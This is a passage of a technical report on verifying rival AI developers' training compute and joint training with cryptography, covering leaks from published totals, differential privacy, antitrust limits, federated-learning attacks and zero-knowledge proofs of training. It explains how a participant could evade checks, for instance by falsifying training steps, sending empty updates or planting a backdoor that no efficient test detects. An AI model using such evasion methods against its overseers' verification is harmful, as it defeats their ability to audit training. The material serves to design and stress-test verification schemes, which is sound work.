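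Even if every developer reports honestly and the protocol works perfectly, the total reveals information. Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar have grown, and three more invented developers, Dogwood, Elm and Fir, join their count. In units of 10^26 FLOP, the six used 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 1, and the protocol announces the total of 25. Each developer subtracts its own figure to get the combined figure for the other five.

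| Developer | Own figure | Share of the total | Rivals' combined figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 8 | 32% | 17 |
| Birch | 6 | 24% | 19 |
| Cedar | 5 | 20% | 20 |
| Dogwood | 3 | 12% | 22 |
| Elm | 2 | 8% | 23 |
| Fir | 1 | 4% | 24 |

Each developer now knows its exact share of the group's compute, which companies would normally pay analysts to estimate. Fir learns that its rivals average 4.8, so at least one of them used nearly five times as much as Fir, or more. Alder learns that its rivals average 3.4, less than half its own figure. Alder has good reason to think it leads, but it can't be sure, because one rival might account for most of their combined 17. If the developers also received a ranking, as the Boston employers do, Alder would know for certain whether it leads.

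Developers who collude can subtract their own figures from the total to learn how much the others used combined. Alder and Birch can learn that the other four used 11. If Cedar joins them, they learn that the remaining three used 6, and if Dogwood also joins, they learn that Elm and Fir used 3 between them. Any five developers can work out the sixth's figure exactly, whatever the protocol's collusion threshold.

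A developer can use public estimates in much the same way as figures shared by colluders. Outside analysts try to infer a developer's compute from its chip purchases, data centres and the size of its models. Suppose they have estimates for Birch, Dogwood, Elm and Fir that are each right to within 10%. The four add up to 12, give or take 1.2. Alder subtracts this from 17 and finds that Cedar used between 3.8 and 6.2, although no analyst has estimated Cedar's compute. If the errors in the four estimates are independent, they partly cancel, and the result will usually be closer to the true figure of 5 than those limits suggest.

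Small developers are safer from this kind of inference. Suppose Alder has equally good estimates for everyone except Fir, and those estimates add up to 16, give or take 1.6. Fir's figure then comes out at 1, give or take 1.6. Alder learns little that it could not have guessed, because the combined error in its estimates of the larger figures is bigger than Fir's figure itself. The developers with the most compute, whose participation the group needs most, therefore have the most to lose from publishing an exact total.

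Changes in membership reveal more. Suppose a seventh developer, Gorse, joins for the next quarter and the total rises to 31.5. If rivals think that the original six grew by between 5% and 15%, those six account for 26.25 to 28.75, and Gorse for 2.75 to 5.25. If the group also published the new total for the original six, to keep its series comparable, anyone could subtract it from 31.5 to get Gorse's exact figure. A departure leaks information in the same way, and so does a correction. If Elm is known to have asked for a correction and the total drops from 25 to 24, everyone learns that Elm had overstated its figure by 1.

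The group can reduce these leaks by admitting members in batches, accepting corrections only before it opens the total, and never publishing totals for overlapping lists of members. It should also avoid breaking the total down. A separate total for reinforcement learning, for example, might include only two developers' figures, and each could subtract its own to find the other's. Boston's software doesn't compute a total with fewer than five contributors, but Lapets and colleagues didn't measure how much someone could infer about each contributor from the published totals.

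Removing the names from a list of individual figures would not help. Bogetoft and colleagues considered having one party shuffle the encrypted bids and another open them without knowing who had sent which. They decided against it because the bids would still have shown a monopolist how much farmers would trade at other prices. With only six developers, anyone in the industry who saw the list 8, 6, 5, 3, 2, 1 could probably match most of the figures to their developers.

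### Adding noise to the total

Differential privacy is the standard mathematical way to limit what a published result reveals about any one participant. It requires the group to add randomness, so that the result would have been almost as likely if that participant had entered something else. Let x and x′ be two sets of inputs that differ in one participant's figure, and let M be the randomised computation. Then for every set S of possible results,

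P(M(x) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) in S).

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. For a sum, the usual method is to add a random number z from the Laplace distribution, whose probability density is proportional to e^(−|z|/b). It peaks at zero and falls off equally on both sides. The scale b has to be

b = Δ / ε,

where Δ is the most that one participant can change the sum.

If the developers cap every input at 10, then Δ = 10, and with ε = 1 the scale b is also 10. The standard deviation of the noise is b√2, or about 14, which is more than half of the true total of 25. The published total would be off by more than 10 about 37% of the time, and it would be negative about 4% of the time. A 95% margin of error would be about 30 in either direction.

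In return, the guarantee holds even against five colluders. Suppose the other five know their own sum of 24 and think it equally likely that Fir entered 0 or 10. From an exact total, they could work out which. With ε = 1, they can't become more than 73% sure of either answer, whatever number is published. Weaker privacy gives a more accurate total, but the protection disappears before the total is accurate enough to be useful.

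| ε | Standard deviation of the noise | How sure five colluders could become, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1 | 73% |
| 3 | 4.7 | 95% |
| 5 | 2.8 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 1.4 | over 99.99% |

The method works well for large groups but not for six developers, because the noise depends on the cap and on ε but not on the number of participants. A thousand participants with the same average figure would have a total of about 4,200, so a standard deviation of 14 would be an error of 0.3%. For a group the size of Boston's 101 organisations, the error would be about 3%.

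Repeated reports weaken the privacy protection, because if nobody's figure changes, rivals can average several noisy totals and cancel some of the noise. The ε values of the separate reports add up, so four quarterly reports at ε = 1 guarantee only ε = 4 for the year. To keep the whole year within ε = 1, the group would have to quadruple the noise in each report, to a standard deviation of about 57.

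### Publishing only yes or no

A group can check whether it has kept to a limit without learning the total. Suppose the six developers agree on a joint limit of 30 and the protocol reveals only whether they stayed within it. If each figure is a whole number between 0 and 10, there are 61 possible totals, so an exact total can convey almost six bits of information, while a yes or no conveys at most one.

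The difference is greatest when the other developers collude against one. If the five other than Fir add up their figures, they get 24, and they learn from a yes only that Fir used no more than 6. The five other than Alder get 17, so they learn from a yes that Alder used no more than 13, which they already knew because nobody may enter more than 10. With an exact total, they could have worked out that Alder used 8.

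The closer the total is to the limit, the more the answer reveals. With a limit of 25 instead of 30, the five colluders would learn that Fir used at most 1. The group also has to fix the limit in advance and ask only once. If it could keep asking about different limits, six questions would be enough to find the exact total, just as twelve comparisons found the Danish price.

False entries threaten secrecy as well as accuracy, because colluders can use them to narrow down another developer's figure. If the five enter figures that add up to 28 instead of 24, a yes means that Fir used at most 2. By repeating the count with different false entries, they could find Fir's figure in no more than four rounds. Allowing only one count per quarter, with figures that the developers have committed to beforehand, would at least prevent these repeated attempts.

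Secure aggregation alone can't produce a yes-or-no answer, because in Google's design the aggregator obtains the total. The developers would need a form of multi-party computation that can compare numbers, like the one the Danish servers ran. Comparing secret-shared numbers is harder than adding them because the answer depends on their individual binary digits, which no server has.

Suppose the servers hold shares of the total, 25, and want to test it against a limit of 30. Both numbers are below 64, so they compute 64 + 30 − 25 = 69. If the total is within the limit, the result is at least 64 and its seventh binary digit is 1; otherwise that digit is 0. Opening the 69 would reveal the total, so the servers first disguise it with a much longer random number, which they have generated together so that each of its digits is secret-shared. They open the disguised number, use it and the hidden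 digits to work out shares of the seventh digit, and open only that digit. For the 32-bit numbers in the Danish auction, this took fewer than 20 rounds of messages, compared with more than 100 for an earlier method. The auction involved about nine million numbers, so the servers could easily handle six.

Mistakes are harder to notice when developers see only a yes or no, because it gives them much less to check than a total does. They can compare a total of 25 with their own guesses about the industry, and a total of 12 would make them suspicious.

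### Competition law

What a total reveals also matters under US antitrust law. Rivals who know one another's prices, costs or capacity can limit competition without an explicit agreement, so exchanging such information can itself be illegal. Training compute is a fair proxy for a developer's capacity.

In 1996 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued policy statements on health care that included an antitrust safe harbour for surveys of prices and wages. A third party had to run the survey, and the data had to be more than three months old. At least five firms had to contribute to each statistic, none of them could account for more than 25% of it, and it had to be impossible to work out any individual firm's figure. For many years, companies in other industries used the same conditions as a rule of thumb.

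Six developers would have met the five-firm condition, but Alder's 32% share would have exceeded the 25% limit. Leaving Alder out would not have helped, because Birch would then have supplied 6 of the remaining 17, or 35%. The conditions reflect the arithmetic above, in which a total becomes a better estimate of one firm's figure as that firm's share of it grows. A yes-or-no answer would probably have been easier to defend than a sum.

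The safe harbour no longer exists. The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, and the Federal Trade Commission followed in July. In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which dated from 2000 and contained what the law firm Pillsbury calls "antitrust safety zones" of their own. The two agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidance in February 2026 and asked specifically about information and data sharing. They were still working on the guidance that July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). An exchange isn't automatically illegal without a safe harbour, but companies have to judge the risk case by case.

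AI developers have particular reason to be careful about antitrust claims. On 18 September four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. The case centres on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own but object to the companies doing it together. Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need an antitrust waiver (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). A standing protocol for counting one another's compute would give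 a future plaintiff more concrete evidence of cooperation than these public statements.

An antitrust waiver looks unlikely. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption.

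The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) surveyed a panel of antitrust experts in November, and most respondents also opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. Some thought ordinary antitrust analysis could already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from a cartel. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that courts may weigh safety benefits against harm to competition, citing the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. If that is right, a safety motive would not legally justify an agreement that restricts competition.

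Several respondents recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have submitted. This seems the most practical route for a compute count, because the developers could show the department the exact protocol and the one answer it reveals. Cryptography would help them defend the exchange of information, but not the accompanying agreement among competitors to train less when the answer is no.

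## A joint training run with masked contributions

Developers could also train a single model together, each on its own data, which is what Google designed its masks for. Every participant would know what the group is building and could test the shared model after each round, which may make verification easier. But each input would be an update with as many entries as the model has weights, whereas counting compute takes one number per developer each quarter. The aggregator would also obtain a new sum in every round. A curious aggregator would therefore have much more information to work with, and a dishonest participant would have more ways to cheat.

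As in Google's keyboard example, the aggregator averages the updates, usually giving more weight to participants with more data. It then applies the average to the model and sends out the updated model for the next round.

Without masks, an update would reveal much of the data used to compute it. Someone who has the model and an update can start from a random guess at the data, calculate the update that the guess would produce, and adjust the guess until the two updates match. Masking is supposed to help in two ways, as Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) explain in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*. Adding many updates together should obscure the details of each, and if some detail remains in the sum, nobody should be able to tell whose it was.

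### What a sum of updates reveals

The blurring is weak when the model is large. In *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024) consider a server that has two candidates for a participant's update and wants to know which one is in the sum. The other participants' updates act as noise. If there are many of them, their sum roughly follows a bell curve, and the server's success depends on Δ, the distance between the two candidates relative to the spread of the noise. A server that balances its two kinds of error makes each with probability Φ(−Δ/2), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. For the pair of updates that is easiest to tell apart,

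Δ ≥ 2√(d/n),

where d is the number of entries in an update and n the number of other participants. Each entry gives the server another clue, and each participant adds noise. With 210 entries and 59 other participants, the error rate is at most about 3%.

Ngo and colleagues tested the attack on two small classifiers, one with 210 weights and a handwritten-digit classifier with 7,850. Each test used a single round with 60 to 90 participants. The server simulated 25,000 updates to estimate the distribution of the other participants' sum, and picked the most distinguishable pair of candidates it could find. With the smaller model, both of the attack's error rates could be as low as 0.5% at the same time. With the larger model they were even lower, and adding participants hardly improved privacy. Sending the model in smaller pieces doesn't improve privacy either, because the leaks from the pieces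 add up.

For six developers and a model with a billion weights, √(d/n) is about 14,000. The bell curve is a poor approximation with only five other participants, so this figure isn't a forecast, but five updates would clearly hide very little. The attack can only confirm guesses, which protects the developers. A rival would have to suspect that Cedar had trained on a particular archive, then work out roughly what Cedar's update would be with and without it. The rival would not know the rest of Cedar's data, but it could try over thousands of rounds.

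Pharmaceutical companies accepted a risk of this kind in a joint run described in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022). The companies learned the aggregated model, but the server did not. A participant could still test whether anyone had used a particular training sample, though not who had used it, as long as every company took part in every round. The companies combined secure aggregation with legal controls and considered the remaining risk acceptable. Anonymity would protect six AI developers less, because the industry often knows which of them has licensed which archive.

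Masks also don't limit what the finished model reveals. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026), a study of medical institutions that pool their results, notes that secure aggregation hides the messages but doesn't limit what the released result reveals about a donor. Noise would limit both leaks, as it does for a compute total, but the developers would have to add it to every entry in every round, and the model would become less accurate.

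### When the participants change between rounds

The compute count leaked information when a developer joined or left, and a training run repeats that problem every round. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (So, Güler and colleagues, 2021) gives a three-party example. Suppose that for one weight, the updates are 4 for Alder, 2 for Birch and 3 for Cedar, and stay the same for three rounds. Alder and Birch take part in the first round, Birch and Cedar in the second, and Alder and Cedar in the third. The aggregator sees totals of 6, 5 and 7. It can calculate Alder's update as (6 + 7 − 5) / 2 = 4, then find the other two by subtraction.

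Real updates change from round to round, so the result is usually approximate. But they change little once the model is nearly finished, and a server can keep them from changing by sending out the same model again. So and colleagues prove that if the server picks participants at random and their updates stay constant, it can almost certainly recover every individual update after about as many rounds as there are participants. According to *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023), an attacker can test for membership more accurately by recovering only the few relevant combinations of an update's entries and pooling the evidence from many rounds.

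One remedy, from So and colleagues, is to put participants into fixed batches whose members always take part together, so that the server can at best isolate the sum of a batch. Larger batches protect better but leave fewer participants in an average round, which slows training. A batch of two would not protect its members from each other. Six companies with reliable connections can avoid the problem by requiring everyone to take part in every round, but any one of them could then halt the run.

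### Lone entries and tampered models

A sum hides an entry only if several parties contribute nonzero values to it. If a rare symbol occurs only in Cedar's data, some of the weights that handle the symbol may change only in Cedar's update. Everyone else then contributes zero for those weights, so the sum for each one is Cedar's own value. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that more than 95% of the entries in a typical update are effectively zero.

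A dishonest server can create such gaps deliberately. In the attack that Pasquini and colleagues call gradient suppression, the server sends the real model to Cedar and a doctored one to everybody else. No small change to the doctored weights would alter the model's error, so honest training on it produces an update of zeros. The sum therefore equals Cedar's update. A subtler version doctors only a tiny part of the model, for example two weights out of millions. The corresponding entries in the update are then zero for everyone but Cedar, and non-zero for Cedar only if its data have some property the server is looking for.

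The attack works with any number of participants, and none of them needs to collude with the server. It would work even with a flawless aggregation protocol. Security proofs for such protocols assume that the adversary can't influence an honest party's input, but in federated learning the server supplies the model from which each party calculates its input.

Before sending anything, participants can defend themselves by comparing fingerprints of the models they received. Suimon and colleagues note that this fails when participants are supposed to have different models, as in personalised training, and when the server sends everyone the same doctored model. Checking that the model follows from the earlier updates would catch both kinds of tampering, but usually requires proofs that take a lot of computation. Six developers can avoid these proofs if all of them receive the sum, because each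 can apply it to its own copy of the model and ignore any model the server sends. This keeps doctored models out of the run, but it does not remove entries in the sum that come from a single developer without any tampering.

Suimon and colleagues deal with lone entries by setting a threshold for each position in the update. The sum becomes readable only where at least t participants have sent something other than zero:

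- Each participant adds extra masks to its non-zero entries and reports which positions those are. It shares these masks with a small, randomly chosen group of parties called decryptors.
- The server counts the contributors at each position and passes the lists to the decryptors.
- The decryptors release the extra masks only for positions with t contributors or more.

The server gains nothing by inventing contributors, because the decryptors would send masks that no participant had added and the entry would stay scrambled. The protection holds as long as fewer than a third of the decryptors drop out or collude. To save traffic, Suimon and colleagues apply it only to the layers that attackers usually target, which make up 5% to 40% of an update.

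The server and the decryptors learn which positions each participant filled. Suimon and colleagues consider this a minor threat, but rival developers might disagree, since the positions could show which rare languages or file formats appear in a competitor's data.

### Checking an update without seeing it

Masks also protect a participant who wants to sabotage the run. If Cedar multiplies its update by 1,000, that update will dominate the average. The aggregator would reject the outlier if it could see the individual updates, but the masks let it see only their sum.

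The usual answer is a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden update is small. In *RoFL* (2021), each participant sends its update in an encrypted form that also serves as a commitment, and proves that the norm lies below a bound B set by the server:

√(u₁² + u₂² + … + u_d²) ≤ B.

With B = 4, the update (3, −1, 2) passes because its squares add up to 14, below the limit of 16. Multiplying it by ten raises the sum to 1,400, so it fails. The participant must commit to every entry and its square, and prove that each lies in a permitted range. Without the range proofs, a cheat could choose numbers so large that the sum of squares wraps round to a small value. A simpler variant limits only the size of each entry, which takes less computation but allows a larger total.

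ACORN, by Bell and colleagues, adds such checks to secure aggregation with masks. Each participant proves that it correctly formed its masked message from the update it committed to, that every entry lies within a range, and that the update meets any other condition set by the group, such as a limit on the norm. EIFFeL and ELSA use secret shares instead of masks. In EIFFeL, the other participants help check the shares of an update, and in ELSA, two servers do.

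Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues (2026) list ACORN's running times and proof size in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), a review of 13 systems for verifiable federated learning in the journal *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*. On a laptop, a participant needs 3.9 seconds per round for a small image classifier and 75.6 seconds for ResNet-20, a network with about 270,000 weights. The proof is about two kilobytes, and checking it takes less than a third of a second. The participant's work grows in proportion to the number of weights, so a single update for a model with 72 billion weights would take the laptop about 230 days. A data centre could divide the work among many machines, but would have to do so every round.

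Even a perfect proof of this kind shows little about where the update came from. As Rizzini and colleagues note, anyone can produce numbers that satisfy the constraints without training at all. Cedar could send small random numbers, or all zeros where the rules allow it, and receive the finished model without doing any of the training. It could also use a small, well-formed update to try to plant a hidden behaviour in the shared model. A bound on the norm is also no evidence of compute, because an update that took a month to calculate can be the same size as one that took a second.

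To close this gap, a participant would have to prove that it produced its update by running the agreed training procedure on data it had committed to beforehand. This is much harder to prove than a bound, and it still wouldn't stop a participant from following the procedure on data chosen to do harm.

### Open networks inspect each contribution

Open training networks face the same problem, because they let strangers contribute chips over the internet to train a public model. They solve it by giving up secrecy. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such run published so far, which produced a model with 72 billion weights. The model was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, so the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D gives about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the EU's threshold. At least 70 participants contributed during the run, with an average of 17 in each round, and each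 was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips.

A validator scores a participant's update by measuring the model's error on a small batch of text before and after applying it. It also compares the improvement on the data it assigned to that participant with the improvement on other data. A participant whose update helps more on the other data gets a negative score, because it probably copied someone else's work or skipped its own. To save time, the validator scores only some of the participants in each round and keeps a running ranking. It then chooses up to 20 updates for the average and scales them so that no single one dominates. Participants upload their updates to storage whose location everyone in the network can see.

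Prime Intellect, a company that organises distributed training, avoided the problem in INTELLECT-1 by admitting only approved participants. That run used up to 112 H100 chips across 14 nodes to train a model with 10 billion weights. In INTELLECT-2 (2025), outsiders generated text for reinforcement learning, and validators recomputed part of the work to check that it came from the right model. In July, *Agora* (2026) reported another open run, in which 330 contributor nodes trained a model with 8.6 billion weights in 40 days, mostly on consumer graphics cards.

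Covenant-72B's scoring would not work with masked contributions. The validator could test whether the sum of the updates improves the model, but that would show only that someone did useful work. To find out whether Cedar did, it would need the sums with and without Cedar's update, and subtracting one from the other would reveal that update. The drug-discovery project had the same problem when it tried to measure how useful each company's contribution was.

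Masking would also undo the compression that makes these networks practical. Covenant-72B's participants send only the 64 largest entries in each block of 4,096 and round them to two bits, which shrinks an update from 288 gigabytes to about two. Ordinary masks would require them to send a value for every position. At 16 bits per entry, that is 144 gigabytes, which would take almost three hours to upload at the 110 megabits per second that Lidin and colleagues assumed, after 20 minutes of training. Developers with fast links between data centres could handle the traffic. If participants masked only the entries they sent, most entries would be the only one at their position, so the sum would reveal them. With six participants choosing 64 of 4,096 positions independently, 92% of one participant's entries would be at positions nobody else chose. Real choices overlap more than random ones, but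 probably not enough to hide much.

### Which claims are ready to use

Rizzini and colleagues list seven claims that might need proof in a federated run, four about participants and three about the aggregator. They count how many of the 13 systems address each claim and give their own estimate of how easy each claim is to implement, with 5 as the easiest.

| Claim | Systems | Ease |
|---|---|---|
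| The update belongs to a dataset fixed in advance | 2 | 4 |
| The update came from the declared training procedure | 6 | 1 |
| The update lies within agreed bounds | 5 | 3 |
| The evidence is fresh, not reused from another round | 1 | 5 |
| The aggregator included the right participants | 2 | 4.5 |
| The aggregator combined the updates correctly | 10 | 2 |
| The aggregator showed everyone the same result | 3 | 5 |

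They consider verifiable aggregation comparatively mature. Tying updates to a fixed dataset looks feasible, but few systems do it. Verifiable training remains costly and rarely scales to modern models. The six systems in the second row include some that prove the training of toy models, others that leave most of the computation outside the protected part, and one that depends on a kind of secure hardware that nobody sells yet. Several more check a substitute, such as the accuracy of the result, instead of the training itself.

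Rival developers mainly need to know what each participant did in its own data centre, but the mature verification methods check the aggregator. Six companies can already check the aggregator with Pedersen commitments, or replace it by adding up the numbers themselves. Testing the finished model would not show whether each participant trained honestly because, as Rizzini and colleagues note, theorists have shown that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect.

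### Rivals with separate models

Federated learning also requires the participants to share the model's weights, which are what AI developers most want to protect. Each participant needs the current model to calculate its update, so all of them have the same weights at the end of the run. That might suit a common project, such as a filter for dangerous requests, but not companies that compete with separate secret models. Cedar could also contribute honestly to the shared model while training a much larger one of its own.

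Splitting the model would not fully solve this. *Agora* uses pipeline parallelism, in which each node runs some of the model's layers and passes its intermediate results to the next. No node then needs all the weights, but intermediate results can reveal the weights that produced them. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *VeilTune* for an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a company trains on top of a public model. A customer who saw the intermediate results for one batch of 32 examples could build a copy that agreed with the original on 99.2% of test inputs. With only the model's scores for each possible answer, the copy agreed on about 94%.

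### Training entirely inside MPC

In principle, the parties could keep the weights as secret as the data by doing the whole training run on secret shares. Xie and colleagues have the latest measurements, from November. In their protocol, one party owns the data and the other owns the adapter. During training, neither learns anything about the other's secret except the lengths of the examples, which are public. The public model, RoBERTa-large, dates from 2019 and has about 355 million weights. Training the adapter for 150 steps of 32 short sentences each took 2.5 hours on a fast local network, and each party had to communicate 3.9 terabytes. Over a slower long-distance connection, it took 27.7 hours. For training all the model's weights this way, Xie and colleagues quote 65.9 hours and 67.4 terabytes from *SecP-Tuning* (2025), which used different hardware.

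The sentences average 17 tokens, so the adapter run processed about 80,000 tokens. Training the whole model on that many tokens would take about 1.7 × 10^14 FLOP by the formula 6 × P × D, which one H100 at peak speed could complete in less than a second.

Most of the overhead comes from the steps between the matrix multiplications. Parties can add secret-shared numbers, or multiply them by public ones, without exchanging messages. But running a language model also requires finding maxima, exponentiating and dividing, and each of these operations takes several rounds of communication. RoBERTa's weights are public, so most of the multiplications need no communication. If two developers kept their model's weights secret, those multiplications would require communication too.

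At the speed of the adapter run, the same two servers would need about 3,800 years to train on the 1.1 trillion tokens used for Covenant-72B, even with a model one two-hundredth the size. More machines would shorten the time but not reduce the traffic, which would exceed 50 million terabytes per party. The protocol also loses more training steps as texts get longer. Its efficient rounding method occasionally produces a wildly wrong number, and the protocol discards any step in which this happens. It lost about 10% of the steps with 17-token inputs and half of them with 100-token inputs, while current models train on texts of many thousands of tokens. The protocol also assumes that both parties are semi-honest and that a trusted dealer supplies random numbers in advance.

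Homomorphic encryption, which lets one party compute on data it cannot decrypt, needs less communication but even more computing. *The Art of Mixology* (2026) cites a measurement of 67.1 hours for one pass through a small dataset with a two-layer model on eight graphics cards. For a model with 1.7 billion weights, it estimates about 47 minutes per training example. Frontier developers will therefore keep training unencrypted on their own machines, and any cryptographic check will have to cover a computation the verifier took no part in.

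## Zero-knowledge proofs of a training run

A developer that trains alone could still use a zero-knowledge proof to convince its rivals that it followed a declared procedure. Such a proof could tie a compute figure to the steps that produced it, which a proof that only bounds a hidden number cannot do. The obstacle is that proving a computation takes far more work than performing it.

### Transcripts and early proofs

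Shavit's 2023 proposal relies on repeating parts of the training run instead of zero-knowledge proofs. Each chip would regularly record a fingerprint of the weights it was working on. The developer would keep a training transcript, consisting of the data in the order used, the settings, and copies of the weights saved at intervals. If an inspector later found a fingerprint on a chip, the developer would have to produce a transcript that accounted for it. A verifier would then repeat the training between a few of the saved copies and compare the results. Repeating the training requires the real weights and data, so it has to happen on machines that both sides trust.

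Zero-knowledge proofs of training remove that need, but the first ones handled only very small models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 protocol by Garg and colleagues that proved a committed model came from running a declared algorithm on a committed dataset. The protocol worked for logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. In 2024, a system called Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an image classifier from 2014.

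Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that proving a frontier training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000. At that rate, the proof for a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang accept the estimate for existing methods but argue that a different design could avoid most of the cost. The best earlier system they cite, VeriLoRA, takes about 250 seconds to prove one training step on a language model with 13 billion weights, and that step trains only a small adapter.

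*zkLLMPoT* saves computation by leaving the training out of the proof. The developer commits to the finished weights, the verifier then chooses some test texts, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts them. Because the weights are fixed before the verifier chooses the texts, the developer can't tune the model to the test. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking took less than half a second. Liang and colleagues timed these operations separately, so a complete proof would probably take longer. This kind of proof suits a rule that every model must pass some test, but it can't support a limit on training compute, because a model's score doesn't show how much compute was used to train it.

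### Recording the run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose checking the training itself. Their design is for the initial run, or pre-training, of a dense language model, one that uses all its weights for every token. The developer must record fingerprints during the run so that a verifier can later pick parts of it to check.

Most of these fingerprints are Merkle roots. To make one, a computer hashes every entry in a list, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single fingerprint, the root, is left. The owner can later show that an entry was in the list by supplying one neighbouring fingerprint per level, while the other entries stay hidden. A list of a billion entries needs about 30 levels, and so about 30 fingerprints.

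Before training, Alder publishes

h = H(H(specification) ‖ R(data) ‖ R(starting weights)),

where H is a hash function, R a Merkle root, and ‖ joins the pieces together. The specification is a complete description of one training step, from the size of each layer to the order in which the chips add numbers. It stays secret, but Alder can no longer change it.

The protocol then runs as follows:

1. The verifier picks random examples from the committed data. Alder performs one training step on them and proves that the result follows from the specification. This shows that the specification describes a program that actually runs.
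2. The verifier chooses a secret random seed and publishes a commitment to it.
3. As training proceeds, Alder publishes Merkle roots for six sets of intermediate values in every layer. Each step's record includes a hash of the record before it, so Alder can't alter an earlier one unnoticed. Meanwhile, a device on the network cables fingerprints the traffic between servers.
4. When training ends, the verifier signs the last record and only then opens the seed, which determines the steps, layers and entries that Alder has to prove.

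Everything except the network record comes from Alder, so without that record Alder could make up a consistent set of fingerprints for a run that never took place. The seed has to stay secret until the end, or Alder could be honest only in the places the verifier will check. Alder's rivals, Birch, Cedar and the others, could each commit to a random number and add the numbers up to get the seed. Alder could then predict the seed only if all of them colluded with it.

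To answer a challenge, Alder loads the weights it stored for that step, reruns the step on its own chips, and passes the results to a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which is software that runs a public program on secret inputs and proves that the program ran correctly. The program checks that the values match the published roots, that selected calculations are right, and that values sent between servers match the network record. The proof is about 200 kilobytes.

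### Checking the arithmetic that the chips performed

Earlier systems prove a simplified version of the computation, because proof systems work with whole numbers that wrap round to zero at a prime, while AI chips use floating-point numbers. These keep only a limited number of digits, so the chip rounds after every operation, and the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

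Chips normally add numbers in whatever order is fastest at the moment, so two runs of the same step can differ in their last digits. The hashes of their results would then be completely different. The design therefore makes the chips add in a fixed order, and its proofs check the rounded results that this order produces.

Rounding also rules out a well-known shortcut. To check that two large tables of numbers, A and B, multiply to give C, a verifier can pick a random column of numbers r and test whether

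A × (B × r) = C × r.

If C is not the product of A and B, the test almost always fails, and running it takes much less computation than multiplying A by B. But the two sides of the equation add numbers in different orders, so rounding would make the test reject correct results too.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues instead have the verifier pick entries of C at random and check each one in full. Their estimates are for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights in 126 layers. A typical entry there is the sum of 16,384 products. Checking one product takes about 90 constraints, the elementary equations from which a proof is built, so one entry takes about 1.5 million. The verifier checks 4,605 entries of each table. If at least 1% of the entries in a table are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is

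0.99^4,605 ≈ 10^−20.

Checking a sample of entries reduces the work per step by a factor of about 100,000, so most of the difference from the 500,000-fold estimate comes from proving less.

### What random challenges catch

The same reasoning applies to the choice of steps. Suppose a fraction f of the steps in Alder's record is false. A random challenge lands on a true step with probability 1 − f, so k independent challenges all land on true steps with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of catching Alder is therefore

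1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 1% of the steps are false, the verifier catches Alder with 300 challenges with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If a fraction f of the steps are false, the verifier needs about 3/f challenges for the same probability, so it needs ten times as many if Alder falsifies a tenth as many steps.

| False steps in a run of 100,000 | Caught by 300 challenges | Caught by 1,000 challenges |
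|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 99.996% |
| 100 | 26% | 63% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1% |

The formula holds only if a challenge that lands on a false step always exposes it. That requires proving the whole step, which would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. At that price, 300 proofs would cost $4.2 million. Cheaper challenges cover only part of a step. If each has probability q of exposing a false step it lands on, the chance of catching Alder falls to 1 − (1 − fq)^k. If Alder tampers with one layer and each challenge checks one random layer out of 126, then q is 1/126, and 300 challenges catch Alder only about 2% of the time.

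The paper suggests a budget of $326,000 for a run of 100,000 steps. Most of the challenges this buys are cheap, and only ten cover a whole step. If Alder had falsified 1% of the steps, those ten would have about a 10% chance of catching it. The cheap challenges would raise that chance a lot if Alder had falsified every layer of those steps, but much less if it had changed only one layer in each. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the 500 to 1,000 challenges used against the most careful cheat would cost $7–14 million.

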